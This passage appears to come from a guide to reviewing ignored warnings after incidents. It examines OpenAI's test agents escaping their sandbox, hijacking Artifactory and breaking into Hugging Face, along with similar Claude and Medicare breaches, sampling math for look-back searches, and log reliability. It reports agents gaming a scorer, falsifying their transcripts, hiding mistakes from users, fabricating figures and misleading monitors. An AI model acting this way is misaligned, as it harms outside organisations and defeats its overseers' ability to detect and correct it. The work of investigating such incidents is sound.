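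The UK government had planned to abolish HSSIB and move its work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The nurse might well be more guarded with an investigator whose colleagues could prosecute her hospital. The government dropped the plan in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's updated fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), lists preserving HSSIB's current legal status among the latest proposals.

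A law enforcer such as Alabama's attorney general can also compel documents. But he is looking for violations, so the people who know most about a bad decision have good reason to say little.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI's outside investigators had no legal powers. They reached an agreement with the company on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

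OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, which is the part the investigators mostly examined. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test contributed.

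None of the questions was about OpenAI's staff, and the agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why the on-call staff let a run continue on 27 June, although that date fell within the period they were reviewing. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so everything the public knows about how OpenAI's staff handled the earlier signals comes from OpenAI.

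OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The scope seems a more serious limit than the redactions, but for a while the data was also incomplete. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of agents at work and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample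 and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. This time they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the collection. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its conclusions would have rested on less than a third of the activity. Any reviewer who depends on records someone else selected can use the same sampling test to check for gaps.

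METR published its own proposal for such investigations just before it reached the agreement. The agreement's terms look limited compared with the list of access that The Decoder reports from that proposal.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the hacking |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for 7 to 13 July, by the third visit |
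| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers, about the agents and the data |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| For deeper work, experiments that remove some training data to see what changes | None |

The investigators disclosed another weakness. They knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected some of their decisions while drafting it and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need another invitation have a reason to be lenient that the NTSB does not have.

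To its credit, the inquiry was quick and did not simply repeat the company's account. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents they studied attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also described the agents' instructions, though only in general terms. Forlini criticised OpenAI's report for leaving out the prompt. An outside review on these terms is much better than none, as long as readers don't mistake it for a review of the company's decisions.

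By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to record all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. It argues for looking at root causes because the behaviour may come from training. If training rewarded an agent for breaking rules, repairing the software it broke into will not stop it from trying elsewhere. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

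METR uses "root cause" mainly to mean the reason the model misbehaved. Reviewers of ignored warnings also have to explain why people did not stop it, and they need the on-call staff's notes for that more than the training data. The proposal would be stronger if it gave the two equal weight.

### How to lay out the timeline

The timeline has a row for each candidate warning. Its columns hold what a reviewer needs to judge the decision, and the last one is separate from the rest:

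- **Time**: when the signal appeared, in one time zone, and which record the time comes from.
- **Sender and recipient**: the people or systems at each end, including who read a message sent to a group.
- **Content**: the exact words or the screen as it appeared, without a later summary.
- **Competing explanations**: what else the signal could reasonably have meant.
- **Available actions**: what the recipient had the authority and the tools to do.
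- **Decision taken**: including a decision to do nothing. "None recorded" is different from "none".
- **Learned later**: everything that the recipient could not have known.

The reviewers fill in the last column only after they have finished the others. This makes them record two dates for each fact: when it happened and when somebody found out. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, but responders didn't find evidence of it until 5 July. If the reviewers put that fact in the wrong column for 27 June, the staff on call that day will seem to have knowingly allowed a takeover they had not yet been told about.

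Reviewers should also add rows for routine alerts and for periods when nothing happened, because a table of only warnings makes weeks of ordinary work look like a steady progression toward the incident.

Even the times of events may have to be estimated. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. It was accurate in most cases, but one event appeared to happen before the message board existed. They suspected a wrong time, a transcript out of order or a mistake about what the agent had done. A timeline should mark such estimates, especially where the order of two events determines who could have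 known what.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face timeline

Most of the facts in this table come from OpenAI, but the source for the approval to restart is Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI gives few competing explanations or available actions, so most entries in those two columns are inferences that a reviewer would have to check with the staff. Times are in UTC.

| When | Sender and recipient | Content | Competing explanations | Available actions | Decision taken | Learned later |
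|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team made the observation. OpenAI names no recipient. | An agent was using a message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An oddity in one run; a wrong network setting, since some runs had limited web access | Report it; look for other cases; close the route | None reported | Agents had been posting messages since 12 May |
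| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted responders | A port sweep, which is a search for open connections to other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. | A hacking test producing hacking; agents leaving the limits of the test | Stop the run; cut off Artifactory; tell leaders | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before |
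| 4–5 July | An outage, then an alert to incident responders | Artifactory failed under heavy agent traffic. Responders found an unauthorised user and signs of a takeover. | At first, simple overload; after the investigation, a takeover by agents | Restore the service; rebuild it; keep cyber tests switched off | Responders took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes. OpenAI told the software's maker. | The repairs did not close every route |
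| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart, but has not named who did | Cyber tests could resume | The repairs had solved the problem; they had solved part of it | Wait; restart with fewer agents or closer monitoring | The tests resumed | Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board later that day |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | None | None to consider | None without a signal | None | Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers |
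| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion publicly, and OpenAI learned of it | An attacker had broken into Hugging Face | An outside criminal; OpenAI's own agents | Ask about OpenAI's data; search its own test logs | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data | The attackers were OpenAI's agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI | Unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory | An intruder; a faulty program; agents in a test | Investigate; stop the tests | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping runs at 17:37 | On 20 July, stolen credentials linked the agents to Hugging Face |

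The rows show more variation than Axios described when it wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". On 27 June the tool worked, and responders read the alert, investigated it and understood much of what they found, but the signal was lost at the final decision. On 5 July responders acted quickly, but on only part of the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed what the team did with its 26 May observation, so outsiders cannot tell at what stage that signal was lost.

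The most revealing part of the chronology is what OpenAI's leaders knew. According to OpenAI, when staff were repairing Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. But responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before that.

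This makes the restart on 7 July hard to judge. If those leaders approved it, they knew of a break-in that their engineers had apparently repaired, and resuming the tests could have looked reasonable. The restart looks much worse for the company as a whole, because its staff had already seen agents communicating in ways that OpenAI had not intended. A reviewer would want the on-call notes from 27 June, the list of people who opened them, and whatever information the person who approved the restart had received. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether nobody told the leaders about the board or somebody did and they failed to see its importance. Better handover notes might help only if nobody told them.

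OpenAI's report ends with a table of key technical events from April to July. The table includes the responders' work on 5 July and the alert of 19 July, but omits the staff observation in May and the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the main text. The omission may be innocent, since neither event was an action by an agent. But a reviewer who started from the table would miss the two occasions before the intrusion when staff saw the message board and the tests continued.

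Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July may also count as a warning, although OpenAI does not present it as one. Most customers would naturally have asked whether the attacker had reached their data. OpenAI had more reason than most to also ask whether its own agents were responsible, because eleven days earlier it had found that its agents had taken over one of its systems during a hacking test. Interviews could establish whether anyone raised that possibility before 20 July.

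OpenAI judged all this in one sentence, writing that with "the benefit of hindsight", "some early signals identified in this report could have ..." It didn't specify which signals or what response, and "could have" is a much weaker claim than "should have". It would be more useful to judge each row of the timeline separately. For example, reviewers could ask whether the on-call staff should have stopped the run on 27 June once they knew that its agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI says that it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It has also announced changes to how staff escalate warnings, and claims that its newer monitoring would have caught the activity earlier.

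To answer the question about 27 June, a reviewer would need to know how often the monitoring tool reported port sweeps during hacking tests and how many of those sweeps turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published either number. It has also not said whether other teams saw agents leaving messages for each other in May and June but did not report it.

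## Searching past records for similar events that nobody reported

Reviewers can run a look-back search of stored records to find out whether other teams saw agents leaving messages and didn't report it. Interviews work poorly for this because people forget and some events have no witness. After an AI agent has broken into another company's system, for example, reviewers would search old test runs for other agents that did the same. Anything they find from before the incident is a candidate warning, and it may have victims who still don't know about it.

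### How to run the search

Before the reviewers see any results, they write down what counts as an event. "An agent misbehaved" is too vague for two people to apply in the same way. "An agent entered a computer outside the test without its owner's permission" is better, but the reviewers still have to decide whether a failed attempt counts, and whether four runs against the same company count as one event or four.

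The reviewers then list the records they will search and write the search. The list needs as much care as the search terms, because the search will miss any event that appears only in records left off the list. When there are millions of records, a fast program usually checks all of them first, for example by looking for public web addresses, and then a person or an AI model reads the ones it flagged. Testing the search on events the reviewers already know about will expose its worst mistakes.

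People have to check the records that the search finds. Ideally, two reviewers read each record separately and a third settles disagreements. They need a category for records with too little information to judge, since otherwise they will label those "no event".

The reviewers also read a random sample of the records that the search did not flag. They may be most tempted to skip this step, because it takes many hours and they hope to find nothing. Mixing the sample with the flagged records helps, since a reader who knows that a record is unflagged will probably skim it.

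Reviewers should report how many records they searched, which ones they couldn't search, how many hits and confirmed events they found, and the size and result of the sample. They should also give an upper limit on how many events they may have missed.

### How many events may remain

Suppose reviewers search 1,000,000 records. The search flags 500, and people confirm 50 of those as real events, so the predictive value is 10%, which is respectable for a rare event. The reviewers then read a random sample of 3,000 of the 999,500 unflagged records and find no events.

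The search may have missed events even if a random sample of the unflagged records contains none. If a share p of the unflagged records contain an event, the chance that a random sample of n records contains none is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n after n records with no events. Here the limit is 0.1%, so the 999,500 unflagged records could still contain about 1,000 events.

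So the reviewers have found 50 events and may have missed up to about 1,000. The search's sensitivity could be anywhere from 100% down to under 5% (50 out of 1,050). The 1,000 is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true number may well be zero. The limit assumes that the readers recognise every event in the records they read. If they spot only 80%, it rises to about 1,250.

To lower the limit to 50 missed events, the reviewers would need to check about 60,000 records and find no events among them. At two minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work, compared with 100 hours for the original 3,000.

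Running a second search that works on a different principle is often an easier way to estimate the total number of events. Suppose the first search led to 50 confirmed events and the second leads to 40, with 20 found by both. The first search caught half of what the second one found, so perhaps it caught half of all events, which would put the total at about 100 (50 × 40 / 20). This works only if the two searches miss events for unrelated reasons. If both depend on web addresses, they will tend to miss the same events and the estimate will be too low.

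### What hospitals found when they searched

Hospitals have the best evidence on how much staff reports leave out. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of detecting harm from medical care in the same 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. The first was the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, and the second was a computer search of billing data for codes that suggest a complication. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers search a patient's record for clues such as a dose of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. When they find a clue, they read further to see whether the patient came to harm, and a doctor confirms the result.

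| Method | Harmful events detected |
|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 |
| Search of billing codes | 35 |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 |

The tool found about 350 more events than staff reported, but these weren't necessarily mistakes that staff concealed. The tool counts harm whether or not anybody could have prevented it, and a nurse who sees a known side effect of a drug may reasonably not think of it as an incident. The billing search also matters to anyone designing a look-back search, because it went through the same patients' data and found a tenth as many events as people who followed clues through the notes.

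Later work supports the direction of this result, though not always its size. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a similar comparison by the US health department's inspector general, found that staff had not reported 86% of harmful events among Medicare patients. Its follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), put the share that hospitals missed at about half. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023) used a similar trigger method on 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals, but did not compare the results with staff reports. It found harm in nearly a quarter of admissions and judged a little under a quarter of the events preventable. A hospital that relies on voluntary reports will therefore miss many harmful events, but most of the additional events a search finds will not be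 the result of anyone's error.

### The AI searches of 2026

AI companies started using this method late and in a hurry. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's later assessment of the same incidents, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that an Australian minister released to parliament.

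| Event | When it happened | How the company found it | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models got into the systems of three organisations | The earliest in April | A search of 141,006 test runs | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems | January | Staff came across transcripts that the search had missed | About seven months |
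| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | A review of billions of test and training runs | Nearly eight weeks |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had identified three incidents by the next day. All three happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed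 anything.

Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched were involved, or about one in 23,500. A sample of 3,000 runs would most likely have included none of them.

The fourth incident shows that the list of records to search may be incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing its own investigation. The transcripts appear to have been outside the 141,006 runs. If so, even checking every unflagged run would not have revealed the January incident. The rule of three gives an upper limit on what reviewers may have missed only in the records they sampled from.

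Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which doesn't rule out milder ones.

Finding all four again is only somewhat reassuring, because a search that catches half of all such events would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. The four are also an easy test, because they came from the same partner's exercises and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider search. Random sampling is also of little help at this scale. If a sample of 3,000 from the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts contained no events, as many as 472,000 could still have been missed. Lowering that limit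 to 100 would take a sample of about 14 million. Reviewers would do better to sample heavily from the riskiest groups, such as runs in which the agent had a working network connection.

When Claude reads the flagged transcripts, the agent's own reasoning can also mislead it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident with the software package, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted its reasoning. Fresh copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them individual tool outputs from that run without the earlier context. This suggests that at least one screening pass should cover the agent's actions and their results without its commentary.

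OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a broader search for misaligned activity by its models, meaning behaviour that their developers did not intend, according to the company's comments quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In an internal test, the company had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held totals, not patients' records. The Australian government had not detected the breach. Its investigation will also examine why it did not, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

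OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister between those dates without mentioning it. The notification went to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed it about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A search of past records can therefore produce a new ignored warning unless somebody decides in advance whom to tell and how fast. Besides Australia's Medicare, OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from some American government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

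OpenAI found some other misbehaviour much sooner. In September it published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. In one, a model looking for financial figures used an access key left exposed online, failed to get the figures and made them up. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* dates the main event to 15 May and its discovery to ten days later. OpenAI discovered another behaviour, from 18 July, on 9 August. Several of the discovery dates listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* fall before the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI found some of the problems without that incident prompting it.

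The disclosures in 2026 may partly reflect a real increase in misbehaviour by AI agents, which had become more capable, but companies were also searching records they had previously left alone. Mediafax notes OpenAI's caution that its six reports do not measure how often such behaviour occurs. To measure that, a company would have to apply the same definition and search to comparable runs from each period, and publish how many runs it searched.

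### Why the search finds more of the same

Reviewers who design a search after an incident use that incident to decide nearly everything about the search, including what counts as an event, which records to open and which signs to look for. This can work well, as it did in Anthropic's July search. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from a hacking test, so Anthropic looked for internet access in its own hacking tests and found three incidents within a day.

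The same search at OpenAI would have missed the Medicare portal, because that agent was answering a question about public spending and its transcript would not have been among the hacking tests. Searching only for the route the agents took would also have been too narrow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through Artifactory, the software store. But OpenAI also describes agents in unrelated work on 26 May that reached the internet through a different service, found six exposed Hugging Face access keys and used one to set up a relay for web traffic.

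Some misbehaviour leaves no trace on a network. In another of OpenAI's six reports, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries of their work for the next stage of a task and included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring detected this sort of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked during that model's training. That is about one in 47, compared with one in 23,500 for the break-ins in Anthropic's hacking tests. A search for web addresses could find every break-in but would find these summaries only by accident.

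The random sample of unflagged records may not solve this, because people checking it for break-ins may pass over an invented figure. The limit of 1,000 missed events would then apply only to break-ins. With little extra work, reviewers could also answer an open question about each sampled record, such as whether anything in it would worry the person who set the task. Their answers will be less consistent than judgments made against a strict definition, but they may reveal a kind of event that nobody thought to define.

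A broader alternative starts from a general sign of trouble. OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens. AI judges found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Users apparently could not have noticed some of these violations. The gain is modest. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, reviewers would still have to read about 50 flagged conversations to find each one, instead of 100. The method also requires a user, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were working in tests without one.

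## What the logs can and cannot prove

A search for ignored warnings after an incident depends on complete and genuine records. Logging automated recommendations makes this review more reliable, but a log is good evidence only of what the software produced and when. It is weaker evidence that anybody saw a recommendation, and poor evidence of why somebody rejected it.

This is partly because each added condition makes a conclusion less likely to be right. In the invented hospital, a reviewer who concludes that the software flagged the scan at 02:14 needs only the log entry to be genuine. Concluding that the radiologist saw the flag and rejected it because of an old calcification also requires that the flag appeared on her screen, that she looked at it, and that the reason she typed was her real one. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer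 is right about the software 90% of the time and about the radiologist 66% of the time.

| Question | How it fails | How the failure shows | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the log complete? | A restart loses entries, or staff search the wrong index | Gaps in the numbering | Compare the sender's records with the receiver's |
| Is it unaltered? | Somebody edits an entry, or a repair overwrites it | Fingerprints that do not match | Compare it with a copy that somebody else holds |
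| Did the alert appear? | The rule fires for the wrong person or at the wrong moment | Nearly everybody overrides it | Recreate the screen from the version then in use |
| Did anyone see it? | The user closes it by reflex | It was open for a second or less | Watch staff using the same screen |
| Is the stated reason the real one? | The user picks whatever closes the window fastest | Blanks, stray letters, one answer that dominates | Ask a random sample of users the same day |
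| Can anyone reproduce the output? | The developer has changed or withdrawn the model | Reruns give different answers | Keep the exact version and rerun it many times |

### Missing entries and the Tesla snapshot

Complete logs matter most when a reviewer wants to conclude that something did not happen or does not exist. Tesla wrongly drew such a conclusion in a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, a Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver said he had looked away to pick up his phone. After a crash, the car's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, and Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot.

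The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out Tesla's explanation for concluding that the car had not sent the snapshot. Tesla lists each incoming snapshot under the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer, and the files inside it under an identifier for the trip. It searched for both identifiers and found neither. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it after the crash to Tesla's servers, where it had been all along.

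The proof was an automatic message from Tesla's servers to the car confirming that the snapshot had arrived, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do, but nothing had yet overwritten it.

Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data, but she did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs for obtaining and testing the snapshot. The plaintiffs' lawyers still believe that the company acted intentionally. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineer on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. That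 testimony is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the data was on the servers throughout. My guess is that both could be true if somebody deleted the index entries but left the files.

Tesla had searched an index and treated the result as a fact about the data. A reviewer who hears that no record exists should ask where people looked and whether the search would have found an existing record. Comparing the number of flags sent with the number received is a quick check. If the bleed detector's log records 600 flags sent and the display software's log records 588 received, the reviewer can see whether the 12 missing flags fall on one night or one workstation.

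The recovered snapshot was good evidence of what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who should have acted on it. A video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and planning a path through the place where the couple were standing. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that this proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. The jury held Tesla 33% liable and responsible for $243 million in damages.

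The data's absence may have harmed Tesla more than its contents did. A person with knowledge of the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the judge should not have admitted evidence about how it handled the data. She refused in February 2026 (Hoodline, *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The case is still pending.

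Even a company that tries to hand over everything will leave gaps. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had an unusually rich record, with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents had sent through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found signs that agents had also exchanged some files elsewhere. Most of the transcripts were missing small parts, in some cases because an agent's computing environment had been reset. The investigators estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

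Even with a tenth of the data missing, the logs are very good for describing what the agents generally did, but less useful for showing that no agent did a particular thing, especially as the missing data may not resemble the rest. The agents' own activity could delete data, so gaps may be more common where they were doing something unusual.

### Altered entries and tamper-evident storage

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications they found were all small. People can alter records too, sometimes by accident. In the Tesla case, the company proposed switching on the car's Autopilot computer to see what it held. An engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that this would start automatic processes, possibly including software updates, which could have damaged the snapshot. The plaintiffs' side worked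 from a copy instead.

Tamper-evident storage is the usual technical answer to later changes. The system gives each log entry a fingerprint, which it computes from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), e(n))

Here e(n) is the nth entry, h(n) is its fingerprint, and H is a function that turns any text into a short code. Finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. If somebody changes entry 4,000 in a log of 10,000, the fingerprints of that entry and every later entry no longer match.

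Someone who controls the whole store can recalculate every later fingerprint, probably in less than a second. The protection therefore depends on an outsider holding a recent one. If the hospital sends its latest fingerprint to a regulator every midnight, an employee could rewrite only the entries made since the last midnight without leaving a mismatch. The outside copy would also show if entries had been deleted from the end of the log, which the chain alone would not reveal.

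This fixes one link in the table well but leaves most of the others unchanged. If a nurse enters the wrong time, the store will preserve the wrong time. It cannot contain an event that no system recorded, and it doesn't show whether anybody looked at the screen. At Tesla, a tamper-evident list of incoming snapshots would have shown that this one had arrived and exposed any later attempt to remove it, but somebody would still have had to search the list.

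### Whether the times are right

A reviewer often needs to know whether a warning came before or after a decision, so small errors in recorded times can matter. Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, checked the times that nurses entered by hand during operations at an American children's hospital. Observers in the operating room timed six events, such as the first incision, and compared their times with the hospital's records. Of 1,217 entries, 17% were wrong by more than a minute.

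| Delay before the nurse made the entry | Entries wrong by more than a minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| 1–10 minutes | 26.9% |
| 11–20 minutes | 36.2% |
| More than 20 minutes | 38.4% |

The study covers only one hospital. The nurses also knew somebody was observing them, so ordinary records could be worse. Some of the error linked to delay may be due to how busy the room was. But it makes sense that a nurse who records an event 20 minutes later has to estimate when it happened. Bradley and colleagues warn that timing errors may make it harder to identify causes in a root-cause analysis.

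Times that software records automatically are more accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2022) compared the automatic log of a medical records system with observers' notes for 101 visits to a doctor. For events such as check-in and logging on, the average difference was a minute or less. Individual entries varied more, with a standard deviation of almost three minutes for the end of check-in. That is accurate enough to show whether a doctor logged on in the morning or the afternoon, but it may not show whether she opened an alert before or after prescribing a drug if the two happened within a minute or so of each other.

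No such comparison exists for when the doctor walked into the room, presumably because that leaves no log entry. When a machine-recorded time and a hand-entered one differ, the machine's is usually the better starting point, provided somebody has checked that the clocks match.

### Whether the alert appeared and anyone saw it

A log entry showing that an alert fired is weak evidence that anyone received a meaningful warning. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes several hospital alerts that fired at the wrong moment or for the wrong person. One was supposed to prompt doctors to check an incoming patient's medicines, but it also fired when a doctor from an outpatient clinic opened the patient's record. Another, about suicidal patients, relied on old diagnoses such as depression in the patient's problem list instead of the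 reason for admission, and it offered nurses no way to act within the alert.

Suppose a patient dies by suicide and a reviewer finds that a nurse dismissed a suicide-risk alert. The dismissal looks terrible in the log. To judge it, the reviewer would need to know that the same alert appeared for many patients who had come in for something else.

Medical records systems also keep an audit trail of who opened which part of a patient's record, when, and what they changed. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (2025) explains that lawyers can use this trail in malpractice cases, for example to find out whether a doctor saw an important note at once or hours later. The trail is better evidence that a doctor did not open a note than that she read it. If there is no entry for the note under her name, she probably did not read it on that system, though a colleague may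 have told her what it said. An entry could mean that she read the note or that she clicked on it while looking for something else.

Researchers who use these logs have to guess when a person is paying attention. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022) reviewed 58 articles that measured how long clinicians actively used a system, and only 34 explained how they defined active use. One common definition, from the supplier Epic, counts a user as inactive after five seconds without input. A doctor who reads a long warning for ten seconds without touching the mouse could therefore count as inactive, and one who scrolls during a phone call counts as active. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* similarly says that people have to interpret the entries and check them against real behaviour, ideally by watching staff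 at work.

The time an alert stayed open is still useful. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 60-word alert takes 15 seconds to read, so a user who closed it after one second did not read it in full. She might have recognised it from the first three words, though, if she had already seen it twenty times that week. A reviewer should therefore check how often she had seen the same alert before.

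### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many systems prompt users for a reason when they override an alert, but the answers are often useless to a reviewer. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) examined about 4.2 million overridden medication alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records that somebody approved the override but not why.

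Staff typed a reason in their own words for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "S" or "Gjgfh". That leaves a readable explanation for about one override in a thousand. This is understandable, because pharmacists who have to get past hundreds of alerts learn which key dismisses them.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) found a similar problem in an older sample of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions. Users chose "other" as their reason 98 times and added an explanation in only 18 of those cases. The most common reason, given for 44% of the overrides, was "will monitor as recommended".

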